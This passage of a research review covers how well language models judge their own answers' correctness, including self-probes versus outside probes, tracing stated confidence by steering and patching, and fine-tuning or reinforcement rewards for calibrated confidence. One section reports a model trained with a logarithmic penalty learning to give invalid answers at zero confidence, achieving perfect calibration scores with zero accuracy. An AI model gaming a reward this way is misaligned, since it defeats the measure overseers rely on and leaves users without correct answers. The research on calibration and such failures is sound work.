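| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.553 | **0.695** | 0.720 | 0.823 | 0.693 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.532 | 0.679 | **0.717** | 0.819 | 0.678 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.506 | 0.710 | 0.716 | **0.794** | 0.633 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.520 | 0.727 | 0.677 | 0.822 | **0.587** |

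Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of whether each model's responses were correct, including its own, but it did worse on its own responses than on any other model's. Gemma3-4B also did worst on its own responses. Mistral-7B did best on its own, though its responses were also the easiest for the other four models to assess.

The two-model formula extends to the whole table by adjusting for how good each predictor is and how predictable each target is. The average self-prediction advantage is then about −0.01. So the untrained models show no sign of self-knowledge that training might have hidden, at least when they are asked a single P(True) question.

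Someone without labelled answers can ask a stronger model, instead of the one that wrote the answer, whether the answer is right. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes a simpler method, in which a second model reads the answer once, without writing anything, and its perplexity on the answer serves as the score.

### One predictor for many models

If self-knowledge adds so little, a predictor might as well learn from many models at once. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the combined records of eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and included the responding model's name in each example.

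| Predictor | AUROC, Llama3.1-8B | ECE, Llama3.1-8B | AUROC, Gemma3-27B | ECE, Gemma3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained P(True) | 0.807 | 0.219 | 0.707 | 0.197 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on that model's record | 0.857 | 0.017 | 0.811 | 0.037 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on eight models' records | 0.890 | 0.023 | 0.865 | 0.029 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained, shown five similar marked responses | 0.862 | 0.103 | 0.796 | 0.119 |

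The untrained score for Llama, 0.807, probably comes from Qwen3-8B. It is close to the 0.819 that Qwen3-8B scored for Llama in the previous table, and well above Llama's own 0.717. If so, the first three rows show the same model before and after training. The method in the last row may suit people who can't fine-tune a model, but its scores need recalibrating. Showing marked examples did not help the smaller Qwen3-8B.

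Part of the combined predictor's lead comes from having eight times as many examples. When the researchers trained both kinds of predictor for Llama3.1-8B until they began to overfit, the lead in AUROC shrank from 0.033 to 0.018. Even for Qwen3-8B's own responses, the combined records gave a better predictor (0.867) than its own record alone (0.835).

Xiao and colleagues also withheld parts of the input to find out what the combined predictor uses. For Llama3.1-8B, its AUROC was 0.781 with the question alone, 0.852 with the question and the chosen option letter, and 0.890 with the full response, so the wording of a response helps beyond the answer it contains. When the input included the option letter but not the full response, leaving out the name of the responding model lowered the AUROC only slightly, from 0.852 to 0.847. The predictor therefore relies mostly on whether the answer looks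 right and how hard the question is for models in general, and much less on the habits of a particular model.

That would explain why it works on models that were not in its training data. For Phi-3-mini, one such model, it had an AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on data from Phi-3-mini itself. For Qwen3-32B, another such model, both kinds of predictor had an AUROC of about 0.877. But Qwen3-32B's own P(True), with no added training, had an AUROC of 0.861, so a strong model can sometimes judge its own answers nearly as well as a separate model trained to do so.

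Transfer to a new dataset was weaker, mainly in calibration. The predictor trained on MMLU ranked TriviaQA answers as well as one trained on TriviaQA (0.896 and 0.895), but its ECE was 0.105 instead of 0.023. Recalibrating it on 5% of the new dataset reduced its ECE to 0.031. It transferred much better than most question-only probes, probably because its input includes the answer, which it can compare with information learned in training.

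At a 5% error limit, the share of questions Llama3-70B could answer was 30.0 percentage points higher with the combined predictor than with Llama's own P(True). Much of that gain must come from training, because Llama's untrained P(True) had an AUROC of only 0.584 on its own responses, and training on its own record raised that to 0.788. The combined predictor's gain over Qwen3-8B trained only on Llama's record was 10.8 points.

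### Why agreement helps the outsider

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that tests like these can miss a model's self-knowledge. Models tend to get the same questions right, so an outside model that can predict only its own success will also predict another model's success fairly well, without knowing anything about that model.

Suppose two models, the target and the outsider, each answer 100 questions:

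| | Outsider right | Outsider wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Target right | 50 | 10 |
| Target wrong | 10 | 30 |

The target and the outsider agree on 80 questions. Suppose we can predict from the target's hidden state, with 75% accuracy, whether the target will be right. The outsider's hidden state allows 90% accuracy, but only in predicting whether the outsider itself will be right.

A probe on the target's state has an AUROC of 0.75. A probe on the outsider's state gives a high score to 46 of the 60 questions the target gets right (50 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.1) and to 12 of the 40 it gets wrong (10 × 0.9 + 30 × 0.1), so its AUROC is 0.5 + (46/60 − 12/40)/2 = 0.73. The two probes have almost the same AUROC, although the outsider's state contains nothing specific to the target.

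On the 20 questions where the models disagree, the target's probe still has an AUROC of 0.75. The outsider's probe falls to 0.10, because the target is wrong on these questions whenever the outsider is right.

### Self-probes where models disagree

Ashuach and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether a target model would answer a question correctly, using Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each probe used a model's hidden state at the last token of the question, before any answer. A self-probe used the target's own hidden state, and an outside probe used another model's hidden state for the same question. They trained both kinds of probe on labels for whether the target's answers were correct. The questions came from three datasets of factual knowledge (TriviaQA, HotpotQA without its supporting documents, and Mintaka) and two of mathematics (MATH and GSM1K).

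Across all questions, self-probes had no consistent advantage. Gemma's states were often the best predictor of correctness for all three models, which suggests that they are more informative in general. The models' correctness matched on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones.

The researchers then kept the probes unchanged and scored them only on questions where the target and the outsider had different outcomes. Self-probes beat the best outside probe on factual questions in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but had no advantage on mathematics questions.

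The gain of about 5% on factual questions means that the self-probe closes about 5% of the gap between the outside probe's AUROC and a perfect 1, not that it gains five points of AUROC. When the researchers added Qwen3-32B as another possible outside model, the gains for the three smaller models were between 0.015 and 0.034, averaged over layers, and two of the nine gains were no longer statistically significant. Choosing the best layer for each probe gave larger gains of 0.030 to 0.081, but this can overstate performance.

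The published gains and percentages imply average AUROCs across layers of about 0.50 to 0.57 for the self-probes and 0.48 to 0.56 for the outside probes on the factual disagreements. Both kinds of probe were close to guessing, and the differences between them were small.

The advantage was near zero in the early layers and grew from about layer 10 to 15 onward. Ashuach and colleagues say this is consistent with a signal from the model's own retrieval of stored facts. But much of what their self-probes detect across all questions seems to be how familiar the subject is. When they replaced each factual question with a list of its names and nouns, the probes kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance.

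The mathematical result may depend on timing, because these probes are applied to the question before the model starts working it out, as were the trivia probes that failed on GSM8K. On GSM1K, the outside probes scored 0.09 to 0.145 higher at the best layer for the three smaller models, but each pair of them disagreed on only 142 to 216 questions. An AUROC near chance has a standard error of about 0.04 on that many questions.

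### Whether testing only on disagreements is sound

Testing only on questions where the two models disagree removes the outsider's unfair advantage, but it also makes the outsider's probe do worse than it should. The probe learned from all the questions, where the two models are usually right or wrong together. On the selected questions, the outsider is right exactly when the target is wrong. This is why its probe fell to 0.10 in the worked example instead of 0.5.

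The gap between the two probes can therefore exist even if the target's state contains no private information. Suppose the target's state in the example showed only how hard a question is for both models, and this didn't help predict which of them would succeed on the disagreements. On those questions, the self-probe would have an AUROC of 0.5 and the outside probe would still have 0.10. The gap of 0.40 would come entirely from information in the outside model's state about its own correctness. Comparing the self-probe's AUROC with 0.5 is a better check on what the target's state contains, and by that standard there is some evidence for private information, but not much.

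Ashuach and colleagues considered retraining the probes on the disagreements but decided against it, because a probe could then get the right answer trivially by reversing the outside model's signal. That is a good reason, but without retraining the handicap remains.

They also discuss the worry that the questions with disagreements may be harder, borderline cases, on which the probes might behave differently for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge. They reply that greater difficulty should hurt both kinds of probe equally, whereas the outside probes lost more. This answers the objection about difficulty but not the one about selection, because choosing questions by the outsider's result would make the outside probe lose more in any case.

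Grading errors are also concentrated among the questions where the models appear to disagree. Suppose a grader mislabels 3% of each model's answers at random and the models appear to disagree on 20% of questions. About a quarter of those disagreements would then be the result of grading errors, which would move both probes' performance towards chance. The researchers marked factual answers by looking for an accepted form of the name in the text, so some grading errors are likely.

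A more direct test would keep all the questions and compare a probe trained on the outsider's state with one trained on both models' states. Any improvement from adding the target's state would be useful in practice, unlike the gain on disagreements, because identifying the disagreements requires already knowing which answers are right.

### How far the two studies conflict

Xiao and colleagues found that a model has almost no advantage over other models in predicting whether its own answers are correct. This is compatible with the result of Ashuach and colleagues, who found a small advantage on a selected fifth of the factual questions.

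| | Xiao and colleagues | Ashuach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | Whole language model, fine-tuned or untrained | Linear probe on a frozen model |
| What it reads | Question, with or without the response | Question only |
| Questions | MMLU for the self-prediction tests | Three factual and two mathematical sets |
| Scored on | All test questions | All test questions, then disagreements only |
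| Self-prediction advantage | About 0.01 without the response, slightly negative with it | None overall; 0.015 to 0.034 on factual disagreements |

Both studies test predictors on all questions without showing them the answer, and in that setting their results agree. Xiao and colleagues did not score their predictors separately on disagreements, so their averages could hide an advantage as large as the one Ashuach and colleagues report. But such an advantage would matter little to someone choosing a predictor, because a more knowledgeable outside model gains far more by reading the answer.

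*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) suggests what private information a model might use to predict its own correctness. Models trained to predict their own accuracy tracked it well on questions similar to the training data. On less similar questions, their confidence tracked how consistently they would give the same answer. Consistency is a property of the model itself, so it could give the model an advantage over other models in predicting its own correctness.

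### What frontier models say about themselves

Neither study asked current commercial models for their opinion in words. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could solve each problem in six benchmarks. The models answered yes or no before trying the problem.

For each pair of models, Moran and Whiting checked whether the model that was more confident on a problem also did better on it. This test uses differences in confidence, which a user can see, as well as differences in correctness. The average rank correlation was only 0.037 on a version of SQuAD without its passages. On SQuAD and MMLU-Pro, the correlation disappeared when they compared models of similar accuracy.

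A set of competition-style mathematics problems looked like an exception, with a correlation of 0.072 that remained after this check. The correlation came from pairs in which only one model had been trained in reasoning. The reasoning models often solved the problem while considering whether they could. The resulting confidence score may be useful, but another model with the same ability could also produce it by solving the problem.

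Moran and Whiting then took one or two models of middling accuracy per benchmark and asked each the same yes/no question 20 times. They compared each model's share of "yes" replies with the average of all the models' replies about themselves. They also compared it with a simple trained classifier that used surface features of the question and of the model's reasoning about its confidence, such as hedging words and length.

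| Benchmark and model | AUROC, own replies | AUROC, all models' average | AUROC, text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench, Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.788 |
| MATH, GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.703 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.706 |
| SciCode (scientific programming), Llama 3.1-70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.539 |
| Omni-MATH, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.619 |
| SQuAD, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.657 |
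| SQuAD, GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.683 |

The average of the other models' self-assessments usually predicted a model's success better than the model's own self-assessment did. Part of this advantage comes from averaging over many models, since asking one model 20 times removes its random variation but not its fixed biases. A fairer comparison would be to ask one other model of similar accuracy about the target model 20 times.

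The shared opinion was not very reliable either. On SQuAD, the models' common ranking of questions by confidence had a correlation of 0.59 with the ranking by how many models answered correctly. The correlation fell to 0.23 after excluding questions that nearly all the models got right or nearly all got wrong, and questions that nearly all said they could answer or nearly all said they could not.

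Predicting whether a model's answer is correct may require little information specific to that model. When Blandfort and Pawar measured accuracy by MMLU subject, only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to individual models. The rest came from some subjects being harder than others for all the models.

### Follow-up replies after the answer

Xiao and colleagues' tests with the response visible are the best evidence about replies given after an answer, but the only follow-up question they cover is whether the response is correct. Moran and Whiting also questioned models after an answer, but only after correct ones, and they asked whether the model could have succeeded without the extra context. The reply therefore doesn't predict whether the answer was right.

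None of these studies applies the outsider test to a QueRE-style predictor, though it would be simple to do. Researchers could take one model's answers, ask that model and an outsider of similar ability the same 50 follow-up questions, and train a separate classifier on each set of replies with the same labels. If the outsider's replies predicted correctness equally well, QueRE would be using information that any capable model could get from the text. If the model's own replies did better, and this held for several models and when the two models swapped roles, those replies would contain information specific to the model.

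The same gap exists for challenges. A model may abandon an answer when a user objects because it had little confidence in the answer, which would be private information, or because the answer looks doubtful to any reader. Showing a different model the same conversation, with the answer presented as that model's own, would help distinguish these explanations.

If a reasoning model still has its hidden reasoning in context when it predicts whether its answer is correct, and the other model does not, any advantage it has may come from that extra text. The comparison should give the reasoning to both models or to neither.

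## Altering the model to trace and improve its stated confidence

A probe can find information in a hidden state that the model never uses when it states its confidence. To learn what the model does use, researchers have to change something inside it and see whether its stated confidence changes. Other researchers train the model to state its confidence more accurately.

Researchers who trace stated confidence mostly use three techniques. Steering adds a chosen direction to the hidden state at one token and layer while the model runs. Patching overwrites a hidden state with one from a different run. Attention blocking stops one token from attending to chosen earlier tokens.

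### Where stated confidence comes from

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, a 2026 paper from Google DeepMind with Kumaran as first author, uses all three. In its main experiments, Gemma 3 27B answered trivia questions and then rated each answer on a labelled scale, without reasoning first. The ratings had an AUROC of 0.71 and an ECE of 0.12.

The researchers considered two explanations. The model might compute its confidence only when asked, at the colon just before the rating, or it might assess the answer as soon as it is complete, store the result, and retrieve it later. The newline right after the answer is a good place to test this, because nothing in the text up to that point indicates that a rating will be requested.

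For the steering test, the researchers took the difference between the average hidden states on high-confidence and low-confidence answers. Steering the newline with this difference raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. Steering the colon did too, most strongly at layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the last token before the answer, at the answer's first token or at the token after the newline.

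For the patching test, they first replaced the answer's tokens with average values, which reduced the stated confidence to the lowest class. They then restored the original hidden state at a single token and layer. Restoring the newline's state recovered part of the original confidence, with the largest effect at layer 25. Restoring the colon's state recovered nearly all of it, but only after layer 30. The model writes its rating directly from the colon's state, so a strong effect there is expected. The partial recovery at the newline, several layers earlier, is better evidence that the model had already stored an assessment there.

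The newline state contains information about confidence as well as about the content of the answer. When the researchers copied the newline state from a low-confidence answer into the run for a high-confidence one, the rating fell, although the question and answer in the text were unchanged. Copying in the state from another high-confidence answer did not produce this drop.

Attention blocking showed the route the information takes. The researchers used a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, and measured how many ratings changed under each block:

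| Block | Ratings changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Colon cannot read the question or answer | about 10%, the same as a control block | – |
| Colon cannot read the newline | about 21% | 30–36 |
| Newline cannot read the answer | about 20% | 22–28 |

The order of the layers fits a path from the answer to the newline and then to the colon, but this is unlikely to be the only path, because even the strongest block left about four-fifths of the ratings intact. With the longer labelled prompt, stopping the colon from reading the newline had no effect. The researchers suggest that the information reached the colon through the more than 100 tokens of instructions between the two.

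The newline had a similar role in Qwen 2.5 7B and on maths and multiple-choice questions. In Magistral Small 24B, a reasoning model, patching and swapping also pointed to the token after the answer, but replacing the hidden state there with an average barely changed the rating, apparently because the model's reasoning tokens also contained information about its confidence.

The researchers also asked whether stated confidence only repeats the token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, while the newline state at layer 40 explained 38%. The researchers conclude that the model makes a richer assessment of how well the answer fits the question. The state at the last token before the answer determines the first word the model writes, but it had no causal effect on the rating, which supports their conclusion.

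But information that helps predict stated confidence doesn't necessarily help predict correctness. On these questions, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens predicted correctness slightly better than stated confidence did (AUROC 0.75 versus 0.71). The extra variation in stated confidence could come from the topic, the type of answer or a general tendency to sound sure.

### Confidence and the later decision to answer

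Kumaran followed this up with the two-stage test described earlier, in which stated confidence predicted a model's later decision to answer or abstain better than it predicted correctness. This table shows the gap (AUROC for the decision minus AUROC for correctness) for the four models without reasoning, each tested on two sets of questions.

| Score | Median gap | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence as a label | 0.13 | 0.05 to 0.26 |
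| Confidence as a number | 0.20 | −0.05 to 0.25 |
| Token probability | 0.02 | −0.06 to 0.14 |

The median for numbers leaves out Gemma 4 31B on MMLU-Pro, where almost every rating was 100.

The instructions for the decision warned the models that some questions had no correct option and that it was better to be safe. This warning might have made the decision depend on caution rather than on the evidence for the answer. With neutral instructions, the models abstained less often, but the gap remained.

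The part of stated confidence that token probability can't explain predicted the decision but not correctness. The part of token probability that stated confidence can't explain predicted both, with a median AUROC of 0.69 for correctness and 0.63 for the decision. So for these models, adding stated confidence to token probability would barely improve predictions of correctness.

One weakness of this comparison is that the rating and the decision are both replies to a prompt that shows the model its "previous answer", while the token probability comes from the original run. The model may react to some answers in the same way when it gives the rating and when it makes the decision. P(True) would have been a useful fourth score because it also comes from showing the model an answer. If P(True) also predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness, the shared format would be a likely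 cause.

The hidden states give some evidence that doesn't depend on the rating format. Kumaran read Gemma 4 31B's hidden state just after the answer on 2,000 questions, before the model was told anything about abstaining. A probe at layer 38 predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, while the three scores in the table combined reached at most about 0.82. A probe for correctness levelled off at about 0.66, no better than the three scores combined did at predicting correctness. At the end of the question, before the model had answered, the abstention probe reached only 0.68 and the correctness probe 0.53, so most of the information about the decision to abstain appeared after the model had committed to an answer.

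Kumaran then tested whether this kind of state affects the decision to abstain. He calculated one steering direction from stated confidence and another from token probability, and removed the part they shared from both. Steering towards low stated confidence made Gemma 4 abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, possibly because the model already rarely abstained. Steering along the token-probability direction also changed how often it abstained, so the decision doesn't depend on stated confidence alone.

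This causal result comes from one model. In Gemma 3 27B, the two directions were too similar to separate, with a cosine similarity of about 0.80 at the relevant layer. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two directions that point the same way, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions.)

### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on maths, trivia, exam questions and common misconceptions. To measure accuracy, they had a model answer each question 50 times and took the share of right answers. They trained one linear probe to predict this share and another to predict the model's stated confidence.

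Both probes worked on new questions. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variation in its target and the confidence probe up to 85%. But the cosine similarity between their weights was below 0.04 at every layer. Two random directions in this model's 3,584-dimensional hidden state typically have a similarity of about 0.02, positive or negative.

Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has a good internal estimate of its accuracy but doesn't use it when stating its confidence. The angle between the probes is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because two probes at right angles can still give matching scores on every answer. For example, if two entries of a hidden state always have the same value, a probe that reads only the first can give the same scores as a probe that reads only the second. Comparing the two probes' scores on the same answers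 would better test whether they measure different things.

Miao and Ungar also used different prompts for the two probes. They fitted the accuracy probe on states from a prompt that only asked for an answer, and the confidence probe on states from a prompt that only asked how likely the model was to answer correctly. They read both states before the model wrote anything, so their results concern its confidence before answering, not its judgement of a finished answer.

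Miao and Ungar also measured the directions by subtracting the average state on low-scoring questions from the average on high-scoring ones. When the model rated its confidence without solving the problem, the directions for confidence and accuracy had a similarity of up to 0.26. When it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. They call this "reasoning contamination". It is a reason to ask for confidence in a separate message, but comparing the AUROC of stated confidence under the two prompts would show more directly whether it predicts correctness less well when the model also solves the problem in the same reply.

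Steering along the confidence direction had a large effect on stated confidence. Llama-3.1-8B's average on maths questions was 45% without steering, 18% with the strongest negative steering and 86% with the strongest positive steering. A direction calculated from maths questions also worked on the other three datasets, though its effect on Qwen was small. Directions from the base models worked on the chat versions too. The confidence direction came from 11 prompts that told the model to express different levels of confidence on the same questions, so it may partly represent following that instruction.

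Moving every rating up or down doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Miao and Ungar therefore steered each rating towards the accuracy probe's estimate for that question, and report that this reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven. The adjusted rating mainly reflects the probe's score, so someone who already has the probe could use that score directly. Steering is more useful when the user needs the model's reply itself to state the confidence.

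### Whether the three studies conflict

The first study found that stated confidence contains more than token probability, and Kumaran's later study found that the extra part doesn't predict correctness. Both can be true if the extra part reflects how likely the model is to keep its answer. Miao and Ungar's study found that the directions for accuracy and stated confidence are nearly perpendicular, which is also compatible with Kumaran's results. In Gemma 4, his probes for correctness and for the later decision had a cosine similarity of −0.01. However, the two studies compared different pairs of probes, and the warning about angles applies to both.

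The studies differ on how much information about correctness the model has but doesn't report. Miao and Ungar attribute poor stated confidence to this failure to report. In Gemma 4, however, the correctness probe did no better than scores a user could get from the model's outputs, which leaves little unreported information. The questions may explain much of the difference. Miao and Ungar's datasets include both easy and hard questions, which makes accuracy easier to predict, while Kumaran's Gemma 4 probes used a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, where nearly all the questions ask for obscure facts.

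Cacioli's work on Gemma 3 4B shows how much of a model's internal information about correctness can be missing from its stated confidence on ordinary trivia. Stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.554, but a probe on a middle layer at the last token of the answer reached 0.837.

Discussing Kumaran's study and Miao and Ungar's, Tran argues that the usual confidence scores can't all be estimates of a single underlying belief. In the dialogues with Qwen2.5-7B, stated confidence fell as the conversation went on even when accuracy didn't, sequence likelihood often rose when the model repeated itself, and P(True) changed mainly when the user argued for a wrong answer. Tran did not alter the model, so these results show that the scores behave differently but don't show what the model computes them from.

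### Fine-tuning the model to judge answers

If a model has useful information that it doesn't report, training might teach it to do so. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) compared three ways to do this with Llama 2 and Mistral models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. They collected about 20,000 answers to questions from 16 datasets, had them graded, and trained each version to predict whether an answer was right.

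The first version was a small neural network that read the model's last layer and left the model unchanged. The second used the same network but also trained low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of extra weights added to the model. The third also trained the adapters but used P(True) instead of the network.

All three were better than untrained prompts on multiple-choice exam questions. When the options were removed and the model had to write its own answer, only the versions with adapters did well. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that a frozen model's hidden states aren't enough for open-ended questions. Their network used only the last layer, though, and later studies often found more information about correctness in the middle layers. In Cacioli's model, for example, the last layer reached 0.805 and the middle layer 0.837.

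Training improved both discrimination and calibration. A fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, the weakest of the trained models, judged its answers more accurately than any untrained model did, including more capable ones. Training on about 1,000 graded answers was enough to beat the untrained methods. Kapoor and colleagues also report that the gains carried over to question types and tasks not in the training data.

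Kapoor and colleagues penalised the fine-tuned model when its predictions moved too far from those of the original, and calibration depended heavily on this penalty. Averaged over six models, the penalty reduced ECE from 0.299 to 0.108 but raised AUROC only from 0.702 to 0.716. Without it, the trained model ranked answers almost as well but gave probabilities that were much too high or too low.

The adapters are only needed for judging, so a user can switch them off while the model answers to avoid any loss of accuracy. But the score is a probability read from the model's output, so the method doesn't change the confidence the model states when a user asks for a percentage in a chat.

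### A reward for honest confidence

Developers often train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward is the same whatever confidence the model states, so a model that says 100% every time loses nothing. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q from 0 to 1 with each answer, and subtracted the squared error of that confidence:

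R = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At full confidence, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores −1. A wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0.

Suppose the answer has a probability p of being right. The average reward is then

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p and negative otherwise, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. If p is 0.6, stating 0.6 earns an average reward of 0.36, while stating 1 earns only 0.20. When q equals p, the average reward is p², which rises as the answer becomes more likely to be right. The model therefore can't gain by choosing a worse answer and stating low confidence in it.

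Honesty alone does not guarantee this. A logarithmic penalty also makes honest confidence the best choice for any given answer. With that penalty, an honest model's average reward is

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.3 this is −0.31. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so the model would do better to give one whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the fact that the squared penalty, unlike the logarithmic one, has an upper limit.

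Damani and colleagues confirmed this on an artificial prediction task. With the logarithmic penalty, the model soon gave an invalid answer with zero confidence to nearly every question. Its ECE and Brier score were both 0.00, the best possible values, but its accuracy was also 0. With the squared penalty, accuracy was 34.4%, ECE was 0.02 and the Brier score was 0.22.

The trained model's calibration on this task was excellent, but its stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A predictor that always gave the average accuracy would have a Brier score of 0.344 × 0.656 = 0.226, barely worse than the trained model's 0.22. The task may not have allowed better separation, since some predictions are equally uncertain every time. This comparison used only one artificial task, so it can't show whether calibration would hold on unseen tasks.

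The reward is higher when the model states more confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones. A model that is right 60% of the time earns 0.36 per answer on average if it always states 0.6, but would earn 0.60 if it could state 1 for every right answer and 0 for every wrong one. How much of that extra reward a model can gain depends on how much information it has about its own errors. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its final answer.

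### A failed experiment and its rescue

Cacioli tried to teach Gemma 3 4B to state better confidence without reinforcement learning. He sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and counted how many were right. He then fine-tuned the model to write its most common answer followed by a percentage, from 5% if none of the ten were right to 95% if all were.

His preregistered plan used only the 1,107 of the 2,000 questions on which the most common answer was correct, so that the model wouldn't learn wrong answers. This removed nearly all the examples of low confidence, including the 729 questions the model had gotten wrong all ten times. The model had been right all ten times on 963 of the remaining questions, so it mostly learned to write "95%".

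The plan called for stopping after this result. Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, which he describes as exploratory. As a control, he also trained a model on the same answers with the percentages shuffled. He tested each version on 1,000 new trivia questions:

| Version | AUROC | Accuracy | Confidence at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.554 | 57.2% | 97.7% |
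| Preregistered training | 0.509 | 49.6% | 98.4% |
| No filter | 0.774 | 49.7% | 49.8% |
| No filter, shuffled percentages | 0.501 | – | – |

Training without the filter greatly improved discrimination, and the shuffled version shows that learning the format alone was not enough. The two AUROCs differ by 0.220, but the paper reports an improvement of 0.168 (95% interval 0.132 to 0.203), perhaps because it compared only questions where both versions gave a readable confidence.

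Calibration improved less. The trained model stated either 5% or 95% almost every time. It was right on 22.3% of the answers it rated at 5% and 77.1% of those at 95%, so its ECE was still about 0.18. Someone with labelled answers could replace the two values with 22% and 77%.

The loss of about 7.5 percentage points in accuracy is a serious drawback. Accuracy fell just as much when the filter left only right answers in the training data, so wrong training answers don't seem to explain the loss. With or without the filter, the training changed how the model answers as well as how it rates itself. Training only on the percentage, and not on the words of the answer, might avoid some of the loss.

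Cacioli describes the training as compressing the agreement of ten samples into a single reply, and reports an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten-sample score. But that score counts how many of the ten answers are correct, which requires the answer key. A user without the key could measure only how often the samples agree with each other, so a real predictor can't be expected to reach 0.999. The probe's 0.837 on the original model is a more realistic comparison. The probe also needed labels, but it left the model's accuracy unchanged.

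On MMLU, which was not in the training data, AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616, so discrimination improved but was still weak. Accuracy also rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, which is hard to explain by knowledge gained from 2,000 trivia questions. The trained model wrote its answers in a different format, and Cacioli used a different program to read them, so part of the change may come from grading. The shuffled version is little help as a control because only 66 of its 498 replies were readable.

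### Predicting the later score before the model answers

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, by Kale, also passes information from one predictor to another, but it doesn't change what the model says. To save computation, it trains an outside predictor to give a score before the model answers. Waiting for the answer takes 2.2 to 2.5 times as much computation.

Kale first fitted a probe (the teacher) to predict correctness from the hidden state after the model had answered. He then fitted a second predictor (the student) to estimate the teacher's score from the hidden state before the answer. The student's target is a probability, such as 0.7, rather than a label of 0 or 1. This can make learning easier because a single right answer doesn't show whether the model was nearly certain to answer correctly or was lucky.

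The table compares the student with a probe that read the same early state but learned directly from correctness labels. The AUROCs are averages over five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

| Questions | Direct probe, before the answer | Student, before the answer | Teacher, after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Maths | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

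Discrimination improved in all three areas, though only slightly on maths. Calibration also improved. In a comparison of predictor designs with 600 training examples, ECE fell from 0.156 to 0.121 on factual questions, from 0.231 to 0.183 on logic and from 0.275 to 0.250 on maths. Kale chose the layers using separate validation questions rather than the test set, so layer selection did not inflate these results.

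The paper's claim that the method needs few examples is less convincing. With 25 training examples, the student was better calibrated than a direct probe trained on 25 labels. But the teacher had learned from the full training set, so the student benefited indirectly from many more labels. A fair test would limit the teacher to the same 25 examples.

Some of the improvement in calibration carried over to new datasets of the same kind, for example from two sets of factual questions to a third. With 500 training examples, the student's ECE there was 0.025 to 0.042 lower than the direct probe's for all five models. It was still between 0.25 and 0.31, which is too high to take the scores at face value. The student had no consistent advantage over the direct probe when Kale moved it between areas, such as from factual questions to maths.

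It is still unclear whether training a model to state better confidence changes what that confidence measures. Kumaran suggests that current training may reward a cautious or assured style without tying it closely to correctness. Running his two-stage test on a model before and after training with the calibration reward would help settle this. If the training ties stated confidence to correctness, the gap between predicting the decision and predicting correctness should shrink. The part of stated confidence that token probability can't explain should also start to predict which answers are right.
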